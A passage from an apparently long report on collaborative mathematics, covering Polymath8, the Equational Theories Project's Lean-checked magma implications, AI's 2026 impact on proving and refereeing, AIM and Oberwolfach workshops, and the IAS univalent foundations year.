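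The public project also attracted help from people who had not planned to join. Philippe Michel, a number theorist in Lausanne, had improved one of the estimates with three colleagues. He wrote in the Polymath retrospective that without the project they would most likely never have published such a technical improvement and would have forgotten about it. After the group used Bessel functions to optimise part of the sieve, a reader quickly pointed out that a published paper already contained the same calculation.

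In the autumn, while the participants were proofreading, James Maynard announced a bound of 600. Maynard, who had recently been a graduate student working on closely related problems, had read some of the project's posts but deliberately avoided competing with it. While revisiting ideas from several months earlier for changing the sieve, he saw how to overcome the obstacle that had stopped him. His method did not need the new estimates about primes, which had been the hardest part of both Zhang's proof and the project's. It also showed for the first time that infinitely many intervals of bounded length contain three, four or any larger number of primes. Tao had independently reached much the same idea, though not Maynard's exact numbers.

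Maynard then joined the group for a second phase. They ran his calculations on a larger scale and refined the sieve, which brought the bound down to 246 after about eight months. Assuming a strong unproved conjecture about how primes are distributed, they got it down to 6, the lowest bound this type of method can reach.

Roughly speaking, individuals supplied the two main ideas and the crowd found out how far each would go, much faster than a string of competing small papers would have done. Zhang proved the first bound, and the crowd reduced it by a factor of about 15,000. Within months, Maynard improved on that by a factor of about 8 with a simpler argument, and the project's second phase then reduced the bound by a further factor of about 2.4. Most of the numerical improvement therefore came from the crowd. The estimates from the first phase kept some value after Maynard's result because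 they still improved the results for larger clusters of primes.

The project also took time from other research. Tao shelved a project that he had expected to take months or years. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who worked on the computer searches, spent most of his summer on the prime gaps and called the pace of improvement addictive. Researchers without permanent jobs took a further risk, since a hiring committee can't easily tell what one person contributed to a paper by D.H.J. Polymath. Maynard and Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor at Brigham Young University, warned junior colleagues about this, although both were glad they had taken part.

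### What researchers found in the comments

Because the participants did their thinking in writing, other researchers could study it. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, mapped how the comments in Polymath1 related to one another and ranked them by their importance to the final proof. A small share of the users wrote most of the content, but almost every user contributed something highly influential. Academic seniority did not determine how much a contribution mattered. Leadership was important, and Gowers and Tao were both the most frequent commenters and among the most highly rated. Tao thought a project needs a leader willing to spend a lot of time keeping the discussion coherent, but that the leader doesn't have to be a famous mathematician.

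These findings support Gowers's hope that brief visitors could help, but they come from one successful project and cover only the people who posted. "Almost every user" therefore leaves out anyone who read along but had nothing to add.

*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, compares the research Polymath projects with the mini-polymaths, which worked on Olympiad problems. Both tackled difficult mathematics under similar rules, and dozens of people took part in both, so differences between their discussions should partly reflect whether the problem already had a known solution. A smaller number of people dominated the research discussions. Comments arrived faster overall in the Olympiad projects, although the quickest exchanges happened in research. Research comments were more polite and stayed closer to the wording of the original post.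 A classifier that ignored topic words could distinguish the two types of comment about 90% of the time.

The same researchers tried to predict which comments participants would mark as highlights. Their algorithms did better than simple baselines and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics, but the task was much harder than telling comments on research problems from comments on Olympiad problems. The content of a comment predicted highlights better than other people's reactions to it. If outsiders with mathematical training have trouble spotting the important step in a long thread, a crowd needs somebody who understands the whole problem to pick it out.

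Barany reached a similar conclusion by reading the threads closely. A blog orders comments chronologically, while mathematical ideas branch and recombine, so participants spent a surprising amount of effort numbering comments, opening new threads and writing summaries. Steady commentary from Gowers and Tao largely solved the problem of separating good ideas from noise, and strongly shaped the direction of the research. The format also favoured ideas that someone could explain in a blog comment.

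Barany observes that Gowers set out the notation in his first posts, using the conventions of his own specialty, so the participants had little need to develop notation from scratch and few occasions to disagree about it. In a field without agreed definitions, people trying to define "agent" together would have to start with the disagreements that Gowers's choice of problem let his group avoid.

### Did the projects stall for lack of new ideas?

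By 2014 Tao thought that Polymath "hasn't turned out to be a game-changer" but was effective for some problems. A project was more likely to succeed if its problem interested many mathematicians and broke into parts that people could work on separately, many of them within reach of known techniques. Projects that seemed to need a new idea had gone badly. Tao told Ball that the participants would assemble the known techniques, work out why each one failed, add a few speculative suggestions and "then get stuck".

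The work on prime gaps fits this description well, since Zhang and Maynard each found the decisive idea alone. So does the Erdős discrepancy problem, which Tao solved in 2015 with the help of results from Polymath5, a project that had stalled within three years. Polymath1 fits less neatly, because the work did not divide into independent parts. Gowers was far from sure that his planned approach would prove the theorem, and the participants found a route he had not planned. But they had an older proof to learn from, and a handful of experts did most of the thinking.

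The second phase of Polymath8 gives a better idea of what a crowd can invent. To get the conditional bound below 12, the group had to raise a measure of the sieve's efficiency above 2. The measure rose from 1.845 to 1.937 to 1.951, then seemed stuck. After several weeks the group stumbled on the "epsilon trick", which allowed a slightly wider class of sieves with a small loss elsewhere and raised the figure to 2.018. The trick was a new idea from an open project, but it was a modest one within Maynard's framework, and the group always knew how close it was to 2.

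Tao's explanation is hard to separate from two others. The first is loss of participants. Barany noticed as early as 2010 that later projects did well or badly according to how many people kept contributing, and the Polymath retrospective describes stalled projects as losing attention at the same time as they ran into obstacles. People may have left because the project was stuck, or the project may have got stuck because too many of them had left. The second is that some problems were harder than others. Most workshops would probably also have failed to settle conjectures that many individuals had tried without success, and it is easier to say that a problem needed a new idea after an attempt on it has failed.

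The rules may have made new ideas less likely. Kloumann and colleagues point out that the rules encouraged quick, incremental posts over the long private reflection more typical of research. The organisers seem to have noticed this early. Under the later general rules, participants could go away to do "some deep thought" if they told the others, and the organisers expected this to be the best way forward in a project's later stages. Maynard, however, believed that some of his half-formed posts were more useful than finished ideas would have been a few days later. Short public comments probably help people who already share a framework, but are a poor substitute for months of thought when people still need to find one.

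### Theory-building, and what is still running

Even the failed projects had well-posed problems. Kalai told Ball that he would like to see a Polymath "devoted to theory-building rather than to specific problem solving", perhaps a slower and less intense project that people could join and leave at will. The organisers had considered something similar, mentioning on the polymath blog that a future project could try collaborative reading seminars, expository projects and "even some collaborative formulation of conjectures".

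Nobody seems to have run a theory-building Polymath. The sixteen numbered entries on the Polymath Wiki are each about a particular theorem, conjecture, bound or question. The nearest thing was the reading seminar in Polymath8, which helped many people understand Zhang's proof. David Roberts, a category theorist, had got nowhere with the preprint but could follow Tao's posts and the discussion below them. An undergraduate in Memphis started a weekly seminar with classmates and a professor to learn the background. These are good examples of spreading a result, but the theory already existed. The Polymath record therefore provides almost no direct evidence about whether a crowd could fix a definition, and the format's weakness on new ideas is only indirect evidence that it would struggle.

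Thomas Kitching, an astronomer who ran a crowdsourced competition on dark matter, suspected that crowds could answer very hard questions but would rely on scientists to ask them, like the computer Multivac in Isaac Asimov's stories. Polymath worked in much the same way, since Gowers or Tao started nearly all of the early projects.

The numbered series now looks dormant. Its latest entry is Polymath16, which began on April 14, 2018 and aimed to simplify a proof about how many colours the plane needs if no two points at distance 1 can share a colour. The wiki does not mark any project as active. According to Inverse's *Dream Teams*, Aniket Kittur later called the original burst of activity "a bit of a perfect storm" because it came when people were trying new ways to communicate online.

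Some related efforts have continued. MIT PRIMES and the company Art of Problem Solving launched a programme on the Polymath model in 2016, described in *CrowdMath* (2026). Each year its organisers choose a few unsolved problems, mostly in combinatorics and graph theory, that they think participants can approach. Thomas Bloom's online index of problems posed by Paul Erdős has led to many online collaborations, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), and listed 685 problems as open in October 2025. In both cases, participants begin with a question someone else has stated.

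AI may lead researchers to keep promising directions to themselves instead of working this way. In September 2026 Tao warned, in remarks quoted by the software developer Willison, that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a "massive amount of AI-powered effort" to solve it first. Gowers had always doubted that many people would share good ideas about a prize as big as the Riemann hypothesis, and Tao's warning gives reason to doubt that they would do so for much smaller problems.

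Tao had lost confidence in the blog format well before this, for a more practical reason. Hartnett explains in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that every new contributor was a new source of mistakes, and the only protection was a moderator who checked everything by hand. As more people joined, more work fell on the moderator, the person the project depended on most. Tao concluded that an open collaboration would need software to do the checking, and he later used this approach in the Equational Theories Project.

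## The Equational Theories Project: open collaboration with computer-checked proofs

The Equational Theories Project tested Tao's idea that software should do the checking in an open collaboration. It began in September 2024, and participants had to submit their results as proofs in Lean. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that by April 14, 2025 more than fifty people had answered all 22,028,942 questions the project set out to settle.

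### Twenty-two million small questions

A *magma* is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation doesn't have to obey any other rule, so the whole numbers form one magma under addition and another under multiplication. A *law* is an equation that holds whatever elements one substitutes for its letters. Examples are the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. The operation appears twice in the first and four times in the second. There are 4,694 different laws in which it appears at most four times. For each ordered pair of two different laws, the project's participants asked whether every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 questions.

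A single counterexample is enough to show that one law does not imply another. Take the set {0, 1} with this table:

| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 |

This is the logical operation NAND, or "not both". The table is symmetric about its diagonal, so the operation is commutative. But (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1, so it is not associative. The commutative law therefore does not imply the associative law. The reverse implication fails too. If x ◇ y is always x, the operation is associative, because both ways of grouping x, y and z give x, but it is not commutative, because 0 ◇ 1 = 0 and 1 ◇ 0 = 1.

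Proving that an implication does hold requires an argument that covers every magma. Suppose that x ◇ x = y ◇ z for all x, y and z. Then every product equals x ◇ x, so any two products are equal, which is the law x ◇ y = z ◇ w. Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 hold only in magmas with at most one element. For example, x = y ◇ z forces all elements to be equal, because the right-hand side stays the same when x changes.

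Computers did most of the work. Participants searched all of the roughly 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements and found 524 that together refuted 13.6 million implications, nearly all of the false ones. The search took 165 hours of processor time. They could not extend it to five elements because there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ such tables. Automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by themselves, proved the implications that hold, about 37% of the total.

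That left perhaps two dozen false implications that needed their own delicate constructions. In the hardest case, participants had to show that x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y) does not imply x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). They took several months to find and formalise the argument. Several people wrote the Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long.

Participants later took up the same questions for finite magmas. More implications hold there, because a function from a finite set to itself that sends no two elements to the same place must reach every element, which is not true of infinite sets. They settled every finite case except whether x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) implies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x, and the mirror image of that question. They had an infinite counterexample and suspected that a finite one exists, but nobody had found one when the paper came out in December 2025.

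### Claiming, submitting and checking

Participants discussed ideas on the Lean community's chat forum and did the formal work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An organiser posted a task, and a contributor claimed it by leaving a comment. A script made sure only one person held a task at a time. When the contributor submitted Lean code, other scripts checked it, partly with tools that replay the whole proof from scratch, and a maintainer reviewed it before adding it to the shared files. In an earlier project to formalise a proof in combinatorics, Tao had kept track by hand of who had claimed each task. The group formalising Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the automated system.

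Mathematicians who write a paper together usually know each other and can check each other's work. Both are impractical with fifty people in different time zones who may not share a mathematical vocabulary. Several of the 34 authors list no affiliation, but the others did not need to know how good these people were because Lean checked the proofs. Lean's *kernel*, a small and heavily tested program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. Many of the project's informal proofs contained real errors, and formalising the proofs kept those errors out of the final result.

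Participants used Lean to check 10,657 implications that hold and 586,925 that fail. Ordinary programs outside Lean derived the remaining answers from these, for example by concluding that A implies C if A implies B and B implies C. A bug in those programs could in principle produce a wrong answer, although their reasoning is simple.

As with the Riemann hypothesis, people still had to check that the formal statements had their intended meaning, so the maintainers reviewed the definitions themselves. They also created tasks, repaired scripts and helped people who were stuck, which Bolan and colleagues compare to running a large laboratory experiment. Unlike Polymath moderators, the maintainers did not have to check every argument by hand, but the project still suffered from having too few of them at the start. For example, participants built their own theory of free magmas before realising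 that Lean's mathematical library already had the concept.

### Why the goal had to be formal already

The questions in this project were unusually easy to state in Lean. A law is a short string of symbols and a magma is a set with one operation, so people could start formalising proofs after writing a few basic definitions. The earlier combinatorics project involved Shannon entropy, a standard measure of information, and its participants spent much of their effort in the first few days agreeing on how to express it in Lean, even though mathematicians had agreed for decades on what it is. Researchers who want to formalise "goal" or "belief" don't have an agreed concept to translate.

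A formal goal also made the work easier to divide. Participants could see exactly how many implications remained, and each could try one technique on a few of them without reading anyone else's proofs. A technique that failed on a hard implication might still settle some easier ones. Work on a definition, such as that of "agent", rarely has these advantages. If two people each define half of it, the halves probably won't fit together, and nobody can say what percentage of the definition is complete.

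The Busy Beaver challenge, another open online project, fits the same pattern. As with the magmas, the definition was in place long before the project began. The goal was to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with five states and two symbols can take before stopping, among those that eventually stop when started on a blank tape. No method can determine for every Turing machine whether it stops, but there are only finitely many machines of this size, so people can try to deal with all of them. According to Bolan and colleagues, the participants analysed about 180 million machines and showed that the answer is 47,176,870 steps. They wrote the final proof in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

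The Equational Theories Project produced some new concepts, including a class of magmas that its participants named weak central groupoids. Every finite example they found has n² or 2n² elements for some whole number n, but nobody has proved that this always holds. This is modest evidence that a crowd can find new questions while working on a given problem.

Bolan and colleagues also developed a sophisticated theory of one law, and later found finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary. They say they would not have found the theoretical arguments if the counterexamples had come first. They suspect they missed some interesting proofs elsewhere because they used automated provers so early. In a field that is short of concepts, a quick answer can therefore do harm if it keeps people from developing new ones.

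### What AI changed in 2026

Language models contributed little to the project. ChatGPT once guessed a set of simplification rules that settled every implication from one law, but on the difficult cases models produced no useful ideas beyond what the participants could already suggest. A small neural network trained on 1% of the answers predicted nearly all the others with a surprisingly high accuracy of 99.3%, though that would still mean about 150,000 mistakes across the whole project.

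By late 2026 AI could do far more. On November 23, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had a randomised algorithm that finds one in linear time (time proportional to the size of the network) and a deterministic one that was very slightly slower. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as saying that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. AI did most of the proving, but the question and its definitions were many years old.

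Results like this have become common. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems in a few months. But somebody had already stated those problems, so the successes are little evidence about progress where nobody has stated the problem yet.

Stating a problem correctly takes expert work even in ordinary mathematics. Paul Erdős sometimes posed problems ambiguously, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the online index of Erdős's problems, had to choose the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Similar work remained after OpenAI's release of October 2026. In *On mass-produced math*, written four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 results, 42% of which came with a complete Lean proof. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

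Open collaboration has also begun to use AI agents. The website Left to Solve invites people to try their own agents on any of 57,410 open problems, and results count only if a proof checker accepts them. The Equational Theories Project worked in roughly the same way, but with volunteers doing most of what the agents do here. Only 1,939 of the problems, about 3%, were already stated in Lean.

### Papers their authors can't explain

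AI has created a different difficulty for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, people can now produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The programme committee worried that such authors would be unable to answer basic questions about their results or say what to try next. It was also concerned about the number of submissions. STOC received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the public list for 2027 on its site has 1,665.

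For STOC 2027, the committee limited each author to five submissions, ended anonymity and made all submissions public. Authors must also record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining their work. They may use AI to prepare it, but one of them must give the talk. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. The committee calls these rules experiments, and they make sense only if a correct proof of an important theorem is no longer good evidence that its authors understand it.

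The same thing happened with some of the most important results. OpenAI's October release included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages that her husband quotes in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, she complained that much of the release's proof text was unclear and that it cited earlier work without explaining its relevance.

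### Is choosing the definition now the scarce step?

If AI can prove much of what people state, people's main remaining task may be deciding what to state. AI's record at judging research gives this view some support. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Wang (2026) repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one below it. The newer models were apparently no better at judging proposals, despite being much better at mathematics.

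But the test has only 92 pairs, so a score of 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing, and the difference between the older and newer models could easily be luck. Other evidence points the same way. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared how AI judges and individual human reviewers ranked proposals on the same research question. The AI judges agreed less with the human panel than the individual reviewers did. They came closest to human opinion on clarity and detail, and differed more on novelty and feasibility.

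*IdeaTaste* (2026) concludes that the main bottleneck is turning a research direction into a workable approach, which is a reason to doubt that choosing a direction is what most limits progress. Researchers had six models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with what people in those areas published in 2026. The proposals covered much the same tasks and methods as the published work but rarely contained the same concrete approaches.

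This measure rewards agreement with the existing community. A model that proposed the right definition of "agent" several years early would score badly on it. However, experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to the ones that appeared in no human paper, so the unusual ideas were probably weak. Neither this benchmark nor the tests of AI judges asked a model to find a definition for a vague concept, so they bear only indirectly on agent foundations.

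AI may also be better at conceptual work than these scores suggest. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one geometric object with another from ergodic theory. Seeing that an unfamiliar problem becomes easier with a different object is fairly similar to inventing a definition, though not the same.

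Proofs are also still hard to get. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems it gave the model, a success rate of roughly 9% in October. In established mathematics, the experience of STOC and Moshkovitz suggests that human understanding is now at least as scarce as good questions. The case that definitions are the bottleneck is stronger in agent foundations, where they were already the main obstacle before AI could prove much.

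Even there, making proofs easier to produce should help people choose between definitions. For logical uncertainty, if someone wrote down the desired properties exactly, an AI prover could work out which of them a single method can satisfy together. It could then look for absurd consequences of any definition that remained. Levine's question about two programs that cooperate by searching for proofs is already exact enough for an AI prover to attempt. People would still have to judge whether those programs are a good model of cooperation between real agents.

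## Research weeks at AIM and Oberwolfach and a research year at Princeton

People who have to choose between definitions mostly do it by talking to each other. Mathematicians usually meet with invited colleagues for a week or, much more rarely, spend a year together at a research institute. The American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) in California and the Oberwolfach Research Institute for Mathematics in Germany specialise in week-long meetings. In 2012–13, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosted a group that spent the year trying to build a new foundation for mathematics.

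### A week at AIM

AIM's format goes back to a 1996 conference on the Riemann hypothesis. The organiser, Brian Conrey, asked the speakers whether mathematicians could be persuaded to work together at such meetings, and many doubted it. *AIM* (Donaldson, Farmer and colleagues, 2024), an account by the institute's own staff, reports that more than five thousand people have since attended at least one AIM workshop.

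A workshop at the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) brings about 30 people together from Monday to Friday. The organisers invite about 22 of them, and the rest apply. Each workshop has a stated goal. AIM's examples are making progress on an unsolved problem, understanding an important new proof and seeing how two fields are converging. Each morning has two introductory talks, and the audience interrupts freely. The organisers choose only the first five or six talks in advance, so they may ask someone on Tuesday to speak on Thursday.

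On Monday afternoon the whole group spends about three hours making a list of open problems. Someone describes a problem from their seat, and others suggest refinements, special cases and references. Only the moderator may write on the board, and does so once the problem seems clear. A session produces between 8 and 38 problems. The staff also tried letting people write up their own problems, brainstorming in small groups, and writing each problem down as dictated. Their impression was that all of these led to less discussion and less interesting lists. The session is a rare example of a routine for making vague questions well-posed. Conrey has noticed that experts in these sessions often disagree about small aspects of their own subject.

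On the other afternoons, participants work in groups of four to six. The organisers put about ten problems on the board, and everyone votes for as many as they would be happy to work on. In a second round each person has one vote, and the organisers go through the problems from the least popular to the most popular. Any problem with three votes gets a group. If only one person votes for a problem, that person gets the vote back. Donaldson and colleagues say they can't explain why this works so well. One likely reason is that people commit to the less popular problems before the favourites come up.

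The organisers' reports in the American Institute of Mathematics' *2011 Annual Report on the Second ARCC Grant* (2011) give an idea of what a week-long workshop produces. An August 2009 workshop on noncongruence modular forms, a poorly understood class of highly symmetric functions, produced a list of 26 questions. Some were exact, such as finding a basis for one particular space of functions, while others were requests for a definition, such as whether a useful property of better-understood forms has any counterpart for noncongruence forms. Two of the four working groups discussed approaches but made no progress. A third found a form that seemed to be a limit of better-understood ones.

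The organisers of the following week's workshop hoped mainly to formulate one precise conjecture for the values of certain integrals, which number theorists had worked out in many separate cases. They reported a "crucial remark" about a seemingly trivial case, which the participants then fitted into the general framework. A week can evidently help people state a conjecture when they already have many examples to compare. Researchers in agent foundations have far fewer such examples.

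### Small groups that come back

AIM started a second programme, SQuaREs, in 2007. According to the American Institute of Mathematics' *SQuaREs*, four to six people work together for a week and can return for up to three meetings over three consecutive years. Some groups continue work begun at a workshop.

One group, which grew out of a 2009 workshop, brought together mathematicians and physicists who study the same recursive structure. Their organiser reported that a language barrier would have kept the two sides from communicating if they had not met, and that they had begun to formulate possible theorems together. Another group, with five members, studied mathematical models of quasicrystals, materials whose atoms form ordered patterns that never exactly repeat. They met three times between January 2022 and October 2024 and produced twelve papers and preprints, according to the American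 Institute of Mathematics' *The View from AIM* (2026).

AIM also gives a prize for an outstanding paper from its programmes. Of the seven awards from 2018 to 2025, four went to papers from workshops and three to papers from SQuaREs. The four workshop papers appeared three to five years after their workshops, so only a small part of the work can have been done during the week of the workshop.

### Oberwolfach leaves more to chance

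Oberwolfach, which opened in 1944, holds 40 workshops a year with about 50 people each, and 12 mini-workshops with 16 or 17. Participants need a personal invitation from the director. A workshop usually has a shared field rather than a list of problems to work through. The Oberwolfach Institute's *Workshops* gives "improving the chances for progress by coincidence" as one of the main purposes. Staff assign seats at random before lunch and dinner so that people don't keep talking to the same friends, and the whole group goes for a walk one afternoon.

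Quanta Magazine's *Mathematics as a Team Sport* describes some of these coincidences, which its reporter saw during four days there in February 2020. Priyam Patel heard Katie Vokes give a talk about a test for a geometric property of certain surfaces, and wanted to use the test on a different class of surfaces. The test relied on nine conditions, and after dinner the two worked out in half an hour that one would fail in Patel's setting. They could not tell whether a different set of conditions would be enough. Anna Parlak, a graduate student, gave a five-minute talk about two expressions that she felt should always be equal, although she knew of exceptions. Another mathematician asked why she expected them to be equal, and while answering, Parlak saw why they weren't.

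Parlak's exchange is a small example of the work agent foundations needs, because someone with a strong intuition learned what was wrong with it. Privacy may help with this. Patel was surprised when the reporter asked to listen in, and said people talking about unfinished mathematics are "in a very vulnerable place". The Polymath rules called for participants to share their thinking publicly, which probably put off people who feel as Patel does.

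### What the evaluations measure

Both institutes have to justify their funding, so there are plenty of figures about them. The American Institute of Mathematics' *AIMatters* (2016) reports nearly 80 papers from its workshops and SQuaREs by that autumn. The Leibniz Association, the German research organisation that Oberwolfach belongs to, sent reviewers in 2023. Its *Stellungnahme zum Mathematischen Forschungsinstitut Oberwolfach (MFO)* (2024) reports nearly 3,000 guests a year, 70% of them from abroad, and a rise in the share of women from 13.5% to 21%. It lists 38 publications for 2022, all in the institute's own series and 13 of them essays for a general audience. It leaves out the research papers that participants publish elsewhere. The reviewers rated all three of the institute's programmes "excellent" and wrote that many new approaches in mathematics go back to Oberwolfach, but gave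 no number.

NIMBioS, an American institute for mathematical biology, collected more information. It asked participants whether an event had met its goals and what they had produced since, and combined their answers with data from a publication database, according to its *Evaluation Summary YR8*.

None of this shows what the same people would have done without the meeting. Those invited to Oberwolfach write a lot of papers anyway. Paper counts also miss AIM's definition of success, which is that most participants start on new problems, typically with new collaborators, and continue after the week. An evaluator could test this by counting pairs of people who publish together for the first time, but would still need a comparison group, which rejected proposals might provide. AIM received 191 proposals in one recent round, according to the American Institute of Mathematics' *The View from AIM*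 (2025), and normally supports about 45 new projects a year. Oberwolfach turns down about half of its workshop proposals. Researchers have found suitable comparisons for some other conferences, but apparently not for these two institutes.

For pre-paradigmatic work, the larger gap is that nobody tracks what happens to the questions. AIM publishes its problem lists, and someone who never attended may solve a listed problem years later. A conversation that persuades someone to abandon a bad definition leaves even less of a record.

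During the pandemic, AIM ran 22 virtual workshops between August 2020 and December 2021. Donaldson and colleagues say they were "definitely not" as effective as in-person ones, although participants also had to cope with time zones and distractions at home. A virtual workshop in June 2024 went much better. More than 30 people formalised parts of algebraic geometry in Lean and quickly generated 56 contributions to its mathematical library. As in the Equational Theories Project, they could divide the work into pieces that a computer would check.

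### Voevodsky's idea

The Princeton year had a much larger goal than any of these workshops. The official foundation of mathematics is set theory, in which every object is a set. The group wanted to develop an alternative, univalent foundations, which uses type theory. In type theory every object has a type, much as a value in a computer program may be a number or a piece of text. Coq and other proof assistants already used type theory.

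Mathematicians routinely treat two structures as the same if they are isomorphic, meaning that their elements match up perfectly. Strictly speaking, set theory doesn't allow this, since two isomorphic sets can have different members. The **univalence axiom** does allow it. In the short form that the Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations and the Large-Scale Formalization of Mathematics* gives, it is

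(A = B) ≃ (A ≃ B).

A = B is the type of ways to identify A with B, and A ≃ B is the type of equivalences between A and B, which are roughly the reversible functions from A to B. According to the axiom, these two types are equivalent, so each equivalence between A and B gives a way to identify A with B.

For example, let A have the elements heads and tails, and let B have the elements 0 and 1. There are two equivalences between them. The first sends heads to 0 and tails to 1, and the second sends heads to 1 and tails to 0. By univalence, there are exactly two ways to identify A with B, and anything built on A carries over to B along either of them. Take the operation on A that gives heads exactly when both inputs are heads. Under the first identification it becomes the operation on B that gives 0 exactly when both inputs are 0, which is the maximum. Under the second it becomes the operation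 that gives 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, which is multiplication. So although isomorphic types are interchangeable, one has to keep track of which identification one is using.

Homotopy theory, the study of continuous deformations, helps us picture how two things can be equal in more than one way. Awodey, Pelayo and Warren explain in *Voevodsky's Univalence Axiom in homotopy type theory* (2013) that one can think of a type as a space and of an identification between two of its elements as a path between two points. Two points can have many different paths between them.

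Nearly all of this was in place before the special year. Per Martin-Löf had developed the treatment of equality it relies on, and Steve Awodey and co-workers had worked out the interpretation in terms of paths. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist and professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, had been working on proof assistants since 2004. The Institute's *Homotopy Type Theory* (2013) describes a 2009 Princeton course on programming languages, which Andrew Appel taught using Coq, as especially important. Voevodsky proposed univalent foundations in 2010. Much of the central idea therefore came from one person with a permanent research post who, like Turing, had learned something essential in someone else's lecture course.

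Voevodsky also had a good reason to take the axiom seriously. He had found that one can model type theory using simplicial sets, a standard way of building spaces out of triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and that univalence holds in this model. By October 2012, when the year had just begun, Pelayo and Warren (2012) could already introduce mathematicians to the model, the axiom and Voevodsky's work in Coq in *Homotopy type theory and Voevodsky's univalent foundations*.

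### The year and the book

Awodey, Thierry Coquand and Voevodsky organised the programme, which brought 32 researchers in mathematics, logic and computer science to Princeton, some only for short visits. Voevodsky lectured weekly in the first term. One working group modified Coq to suit univalent foundations and had a usable system ready for the second term. Another formalised results from homotopy theory.

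A third group, which Peter Aczel had proposed, wanted a way to write type theory in ordinary mathematical English. Mathematicians writing in English follow conventions that make it possible, in principle, to translate their proofs into set theory, but type theorists had no such conventions. According to Shulman (2013), in *The HoTT Book*, the group "met a few times and had some good arguments" before realising that it needed something to focus on. Its members began to write up recent results as if they were chapters of a book, partly to make themselves settle on uniform conventions, and eventually noticed that they really were writing a book.

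Bauer (2013), in *The HoTT book*, reports that two dozen mathematicians wrote its 600 pages in less than half a year. *Discussing 'Homotopy Type Theory'* (2022) puts the number of authors at 27, plus visitors and students. The book names only the Univalent Foundations Program as its author, and a group small enough to fit around a large table wrote most of the text. They used GitHub to store the files and to plan and discuss the work. Bauer thought the group had become much more productive because its members shared half-finished ideas and forgot who had contributed what.

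When the book came out in June 2013, the group released its source files under a licence that lets anyone correct, translate or sell it, and invited the public to send improvements. A closed group had already settled the conventions and written the text, so the public helped with checking and spreading the work. The authors had also formalised the hardest parts in proof assistants before writing them up in English, because they found formalising easier.

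The book included new research as well as known results. Shulman says much of the chapter on homotopy theory was new work from that winter and spring, including calculations of homotopy groups of spheres, which classify the ways of wrapping one sphere around another. The authors also compared several equivalent definitions of "equivalence" between types, a modest version of the convergence that made people trust the definition of computability.

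### Uptake and objections

Researchers have continued to build on the programme. *An introduction to univalent foundations for mathematicians* (2017) explains it to a wider audience, and the textbook *Introduction to Homotopy Type Theory* (2022) cites further models, computer libraries and calculations. This later work is good evidence that the ideas were fruitful. It is weaker evidence that they convinced people outside the programme, because Shulman, Coquand and other participants in the special year produced some of the most important parts.

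*Homotopy Type Theory* describes univalent foundations as "very much a work in progress" and predicts that the eventual theory will look different. Some of the gaps came up as soon as the book appeared, in the comments on Shulman's announcement. Jacob Lurie, a leading researcher on higher categories, asked exactly what kind of mathematical structure the theory described. Shulman replied that there was a precise conjecture for a basic version without univalence, but he did not know whether anyone had written one down for the full version. He added that nobody could agree on the exact definition of a category needed to connect the two subjects. After a year of daily contact, Shulman, Awodey and André Joyal each still had a slightly different one.

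Another difficulty is that univalence contradicts the axiom of choice, a standard principle of set theory, when that axiom is applied to every type. The authors therefore restricted the axiom to types that behave like ordinary sets. This covers most familiar uses, but mathematicians who switch have to learn where the restriction applies. They also have to learn type theory, which Shulman admitted is very difficult to explain to them.

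*Homotopy Type Theory* suggested that univalent foundations could eventually replace set theory as the usual background for ordinary mathematics, but this has not happened. Proof assistants have become important, as the programme's participants hoped, but the Equational Theories Project and AIM's algebraic geometry workshop both used Lean, whose logic is incompatible with univalence. In Lean, any two proofs of the same equation count as equal, so there is at most one way to identify the heads-and-tails type with the type containing 0 and 1, whereas univalence requires two.

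### What the extra time was for

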